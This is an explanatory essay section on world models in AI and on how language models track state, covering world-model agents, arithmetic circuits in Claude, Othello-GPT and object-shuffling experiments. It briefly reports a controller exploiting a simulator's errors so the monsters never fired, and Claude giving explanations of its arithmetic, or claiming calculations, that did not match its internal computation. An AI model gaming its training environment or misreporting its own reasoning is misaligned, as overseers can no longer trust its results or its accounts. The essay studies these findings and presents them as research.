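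In the shooting game, the agent has to dodge fireballs, and its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. The memory network also predicted whether the agent would die, so it could replace the game. From a starting z, the controller picks an action, the memory network samples the next z, and the controller uses that sample in place of a real observation. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the memory network's simulation. In the real game, it then survived for about 1,100 steps on average, well above the 750 needed to solve the task.

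The finished agents had an explicit simulator but chose each move without running it forward to compare possible futures. In the shooting game, that comparison took place during training, when the evolution strategy ranked controllers by how long they survived in imagined games. The racing controller was trained in the racing game itself. From the memory network, it used only the state, which carries information about what is likely to happen next. Adding that state to the controller's input raised its average score from 632 to 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the task.

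The controller also learned to exploit the simulator's errors. In some early runs, it found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing. Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by raising the temperature, a setting that makes the sampled futures more random.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the imagined game | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
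| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, no matter what the agent did, so the controller learned nothing useful and did slightly worse in the real game than random play (210 steps).

Later systems kept the loop and changed how the parts learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how the Dreamer series merged vision and memory into one jointly trained model. Zhong and colleagues cite a recent member of the series, DreamerV3 (2025), as evidence that learned dynamics can generalise well across diverse tasks. Oh writes the loop that many modern systems share as

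hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) when there is a real observation xₜ

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ) when there is none

The first line updates the memory with the last state and action. The second uses what the system observes to correct its estimate of the current state. During an imagined run, the system uses the third line instead of the second and feeds ẑₜ back into the first. It can do this for several sequences of actions and compare the results.

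### Which of these steps a language model performs

Researchers have good evidence for the first step, encoding a state, at least in small worlds such as Othello and the taxi routes. They also have some evidence for the second step, predicting the next state. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted a starting junction, the taxi model usually arrived at the correct next one.

A language model can repeat the step by writing down a position, a move and the resulting position, then continuing from that text. Anyone can check the written positions, but written steps do not always reflect what the model computed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64, where Claude's written steps matched internal features representing an intermediate step, the square root of 64. When the problem required the cosine of a large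 number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it.

Repeating the step without writing anything is harder, because one pass through the network allows at most one successive step per layer. The closest case to choosing between possible futures is Haiku's rhyme planning, but the attribution graph showed no comparison of alternative lines.

A language model can encode the state of a world without simulating that world, so finding the encoding doesn't show how the model gets from a list of actions to the resulting state. Researchers have worked this out in some detail for a few simple tasks.

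### Adding 36 and 59 by two routes

A model could add 36 and 59 using the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. It could also have memorised the answer. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku instead uses two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit exactly.

For 36 + 59, the last-digit path needs only the 6 and the 9, whose sum ends in 5. The size path needs only a rough idea of each number. If it estimates the total at, say, 92, the closest number ending in 5 is 95. The model never has to carry the 1, because the estimate covers both whole numbers, not just their tens digits.

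Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so this method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 101 would lead to 105. The typical mistake is therefore an answer off by exactly ten. Someone who forgets to carry also makes mistakes of ten, but their answer is always too low, and only on sums that need a carry. The two-path method could err in either direction on any sum.

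The edits described earlier fit this account, because they changed the last digit of the answer but kept the sum in the nineties.

When asked how it got 95, Claude describes carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. Claude's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it got the answer.

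The method is a shortcut because it skips the carry that the model's explanation relies on. For small numbers, it is still a valid way to add if the estimate is good enough. But the estimate has to be within 5 of the correct sum, which requires much greater relative precision when the sum is in the millions. A model that relied on these two paths alone should therefore do much worse on larger numbers.

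Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark report that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating their helices to produce the helix for the sum. Suppose, for example, that the helix makes one full turn every ten numbers, so that the angle gives the last digit and the height gives the size. Then 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn and 180 degrees, which is the angle for 5. The heights add up to 95. A representation like this could supply both a last digit and an estimate, so the two accounts may be more compatible than they look, although they concern different models.

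### Othello-GPT's local rules

Editing Othello-GPT's internal board changes its moves in the expected way, so the network uses the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report, examines how the network computes that board from the list of moves. The report's best guess is that the network combines many independent rules, each of which covers a small part of the board.

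One such rule is that if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to belong to the opponent. This is a reasonable guess, because every move has to trap discs in some line, and the line through B4 and C4 is a candidate. But the move may have trapped discs in another direction. When B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, the rule shifts the network's estimate of the board toward the wrong state, and the network reaches the correct state only in later layers. The researchers often saw the probabilities for a square rise and fall from layer to layer, as we would expect if imperfect rules were correcting one another.

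The network also seems to use local rules to work out the legal moves from the board. A move is legal if at least one line from that square has the right pattern of discs. There are 15 to 18 such patterns for each square and 1,036 for the whole board. The researchers looked for neurons that are active when any of a group of these patterns is present. Neurons in three of the eight layers detected 75% of the patterns almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 on a measure that penalises both missed patterns and false alarms.

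These pattern detectors are local, but the rules of Othello define a legal move by exactly these patterns. A network with an accurate detector for each pattern would therefore have the complete rule, as a list of cases. The guess about A4 is different because it can be wrong.

The researchers also switched off pattern neurons. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of only 1.5%, which could mean that several neurons do the same job or that each one has little effect. In the last layer, it raised the probability by an average of 15%, so those neurons normally make legal moves less likely. The researchers suspect that they even out the probabilities, since the network learned from games in which every legal move was equally likely.

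A reader's comment on the report gives a reason to expect this kind of solution. To know which discs a move captures, a player needs to know who owned them before the move. But if the network finishes computing the board at a late layer, it can use that board for the next move only in the layers after that. The network therefore has to work with partly computed boards. The taxi model faces the same constraint and does use its estimates from earlier steps, but it has 48 layers to refine them, compared with Othello-GPT's eight.

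The researchers do not claim to have ruled out a single compact algorithm that runs alongside the rules. They also warn that Othello-GPT, with 25 million parameters, may be so large for its task that it has room for thousands of special cases. A smaller network might have to learn a more general method.

### Tracking shuffled objects

A transformer can learn more than a collection of local rules. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow three or five objects through a series of rearrangements and give their order after each one. The task is simple, but researchers have shown that many other tasks, including simulating any finite automaton, can be rewritten as the five-object version. Most of the models had already been trained on ordinary text before they were fine-tuned on sequences of 100 rearrangements.

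Suppose the objects start in the order ABC, and the actions are "swap the first two", "swap the last two", "swap the first two" and "swap the last two". A step-by-step simulator would compute BAC, then BCA, then CBA, then CAB. It would need one layer per action, so about 100 layers for the full sequences.

The first method that Li and colleagues found, the associative algorithm, combines actions before it applies them. The first two swaps together move the first object to the end, and so do the last two. One layer can work out both pairs at once, and the next layer combines the two results, which gives CAB. Each layer doubles the number of actions covered:

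(combined effect of the last 2ˡ actions) = (the 2ˡ⁻¹ actions before those) followed by (the last 2ˡ⁻¹ actions)

where l is the number of the layer. Seven layers are enough for 128 actions.

The second method, the parity-associative algorithm, starts with a heuristic. Every rearrangement is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps, and the model can find the parity of the whole sequence in its early layers by counting the odd actions. The example has four swaps, so the total is even, which leaves only ABC, BCA and CAB. The model then uses something like the associative algorithm to choose among these three.

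Li and colleagues told the methods apart with edits and probes. They changed the first action in a sequence, then restored the original activations over the first part of the sequence, one layer at a time. If the model worked step by step, the part they had to restore to recover the original answer should grow by one position per layer. It grew roughly exponentially, as expected if each layer doubles the number of actions covered. In models of the second type, they could also read the parity from the early layers, and they found attention heads that attended mainly to odd actions. They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. They describe the match with each algorithm as necessary but not sufficient evidence, because the real computation is probably messier.

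Both kinds of model are almost perfect up to about the length of the training sequences, and then their accuracy drops steeply. Models that use the associative algorithm start getting parity and order wrong at the same length. The others start getting the order wrong at shorter lengths, where they still get the parity right. In the example, such a model might answer ABC or BCA, but not BAC. Models with the associative algorithm generally did better on longer sequences.

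The number of layers does not explain the sudden drop, because the associative algorithm can handle 256 actions with eight layers, and the standard model in these experiments has twelve. The models seem to have learned a method that could in principle work for any length, but their version of it works only for the lengths they saw in training.

The associative algorithm does track a true state, but passes it on in an unusual sequence. In its ideal form, the model computes the state after action 52 by combining the finished state after action 20 with the joint effect of actions 21 to 52. Changing the finished state after action 20 would change the model's answers after actions 20, 52 and 84, but not its answer after action 21. In a step-by-step simulator, the same change would alter every later answer. A researcher who tested only the answer after action 21 would wrongly conclude that the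 model never uses its earlier states.

### Do local rules rule out a world model?

People sometimes take results like those for Othello as proof that language models have no world model. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The model reaches its answers by many local rules.
2. Local rules do not produce a state that stands for the world as a whole.
3. A model without such a state has no world model.
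4. Therefore the model has no world model.

The first premise needs separate evidence for each task. It is plausible for Othello-GPT but much less so for the models that learned the associative algorithm, which combine actions in the same way throughout the sequence. The parity-associative models use both a heuristic and a more general procedure, so finding one shortcut in a model doesn't show that the rest of its computation is also shortcuts.

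The second premise is false. Othello-GPT's rules all contribute to the same internal board, and changing one disc on that board changes which moves the network predicts on other squares. A model can represent the whole board even if each of its rules computes only part of it. The definition of a world representation concerns only whether a model has a state, not how the model computes it.

The third premise depends on what "world model" means. If it means a representation that the model uses, the argument fails at the second premise. If it means an explicit simulator, the conclusion may well be right, but it hardly depends on whether the model uses local rules. A model could work out the board from the list of moves by a general method and still have no way to run the game forward.

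Local rules matter for reliability because they affect where a model fails. If Othello-GPT depends on guesses like the one about A4, its mistakes should cluster on boards where several guesses are wrong at once, even early in the game. A model that updates a state step by step should instead make more mistakes as the sequence grows, whatever the position. The researchers suggest that Othello-GPT's few illegal predictions are rare cases that its rules handle badly, but they had not yet checked. One could test this by constructing boards where the known rules give wrong answers and comparing the model's error rate on them with its error rate on equally long games where the rules work.

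### The case for building simulators

Some researchers conclude that a machine should have an explicit simulator instead of whatever a network picks up from text. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is the best-known advocate of this view. Oh argues that an explicit simulator separates knowledge of how the world works from the system's goals, so the system can keep that knowledge when it gets a new goal. Oh also argues that a robot or a car could use one to simulate a dangerous action without taking it.

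A deeper reason concerns what text can teach, which Oh explains using computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing. People who take aspirin usually have a headache, so reading that someone took an aspirin is evidence that they have one, but giving someone an aspirin does not make a headache more likely. A system that has learned only which events go together could confuse correlation with causation, while one that has acted and observed the results has direct evidence about what its actions do.

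Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, explains why training on text may nevertheless teach a model about actions. Text is full of descriptions of what people did and what happened next, and predicting it can involve three different tasks:

- **Predicting a result**, p(result | situation, action). "She dropped the glass on the stone floor, and it" continues with "shattered".
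- **Inferring an action**, p(action | situation, result). "The glass lay in pieces. She must have" continues with "dropped it".
- **Choosing an action**, p(action | situation). "The glass was about to fall, so she" continues with "caught it".

A simulator's transition rule does the first of these. Text contains medical trials, instructions and explanations of causes, as well as reports of events that happen to go together. The information is therefore available in text, but experiments are needed to show whether a model extracts it and whether it can apply it several times in a row.

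Training a model to predict further ahead does not solve the problem by itself. Zhong and colleagues show this with five states and two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. A small linear model trained to predict only the next state learned just the steps in these routes. When they also trained it to predict two states ahead, it began to favour a step from A to D, which never occurs in the data. C and D both lead to E, so rewarding the model for reaching E from A strengthened the steps from A to both.

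The measurements so far come mostly from small, closed worlds. The taxi model predicts the result of most moves, and the models that track shuffled objects are almost perfect up to their training length. But in the random walks and random Othello games, nobody chose the moves for a reason, so the correct prediction is the same whether a move is observed or imposed. Success there does not show that a model can distinguish observed actions from imposed ones in ordinary text, where people take aspirin because they have a headache.

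Li and colleagues found that Pythia models first trained on ordinary text tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the less robust one. GPT-2 models were split about evenly with or without such training. Models of both families that had not been trained on text always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained on artificial documents made up of six symbols, some of which occurred together more often than others. Those documents described no actions or results, so the advantage of training on text may have nothing to do with the text's descriptions of the world. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use either algorithm to follow situations described in natural language.
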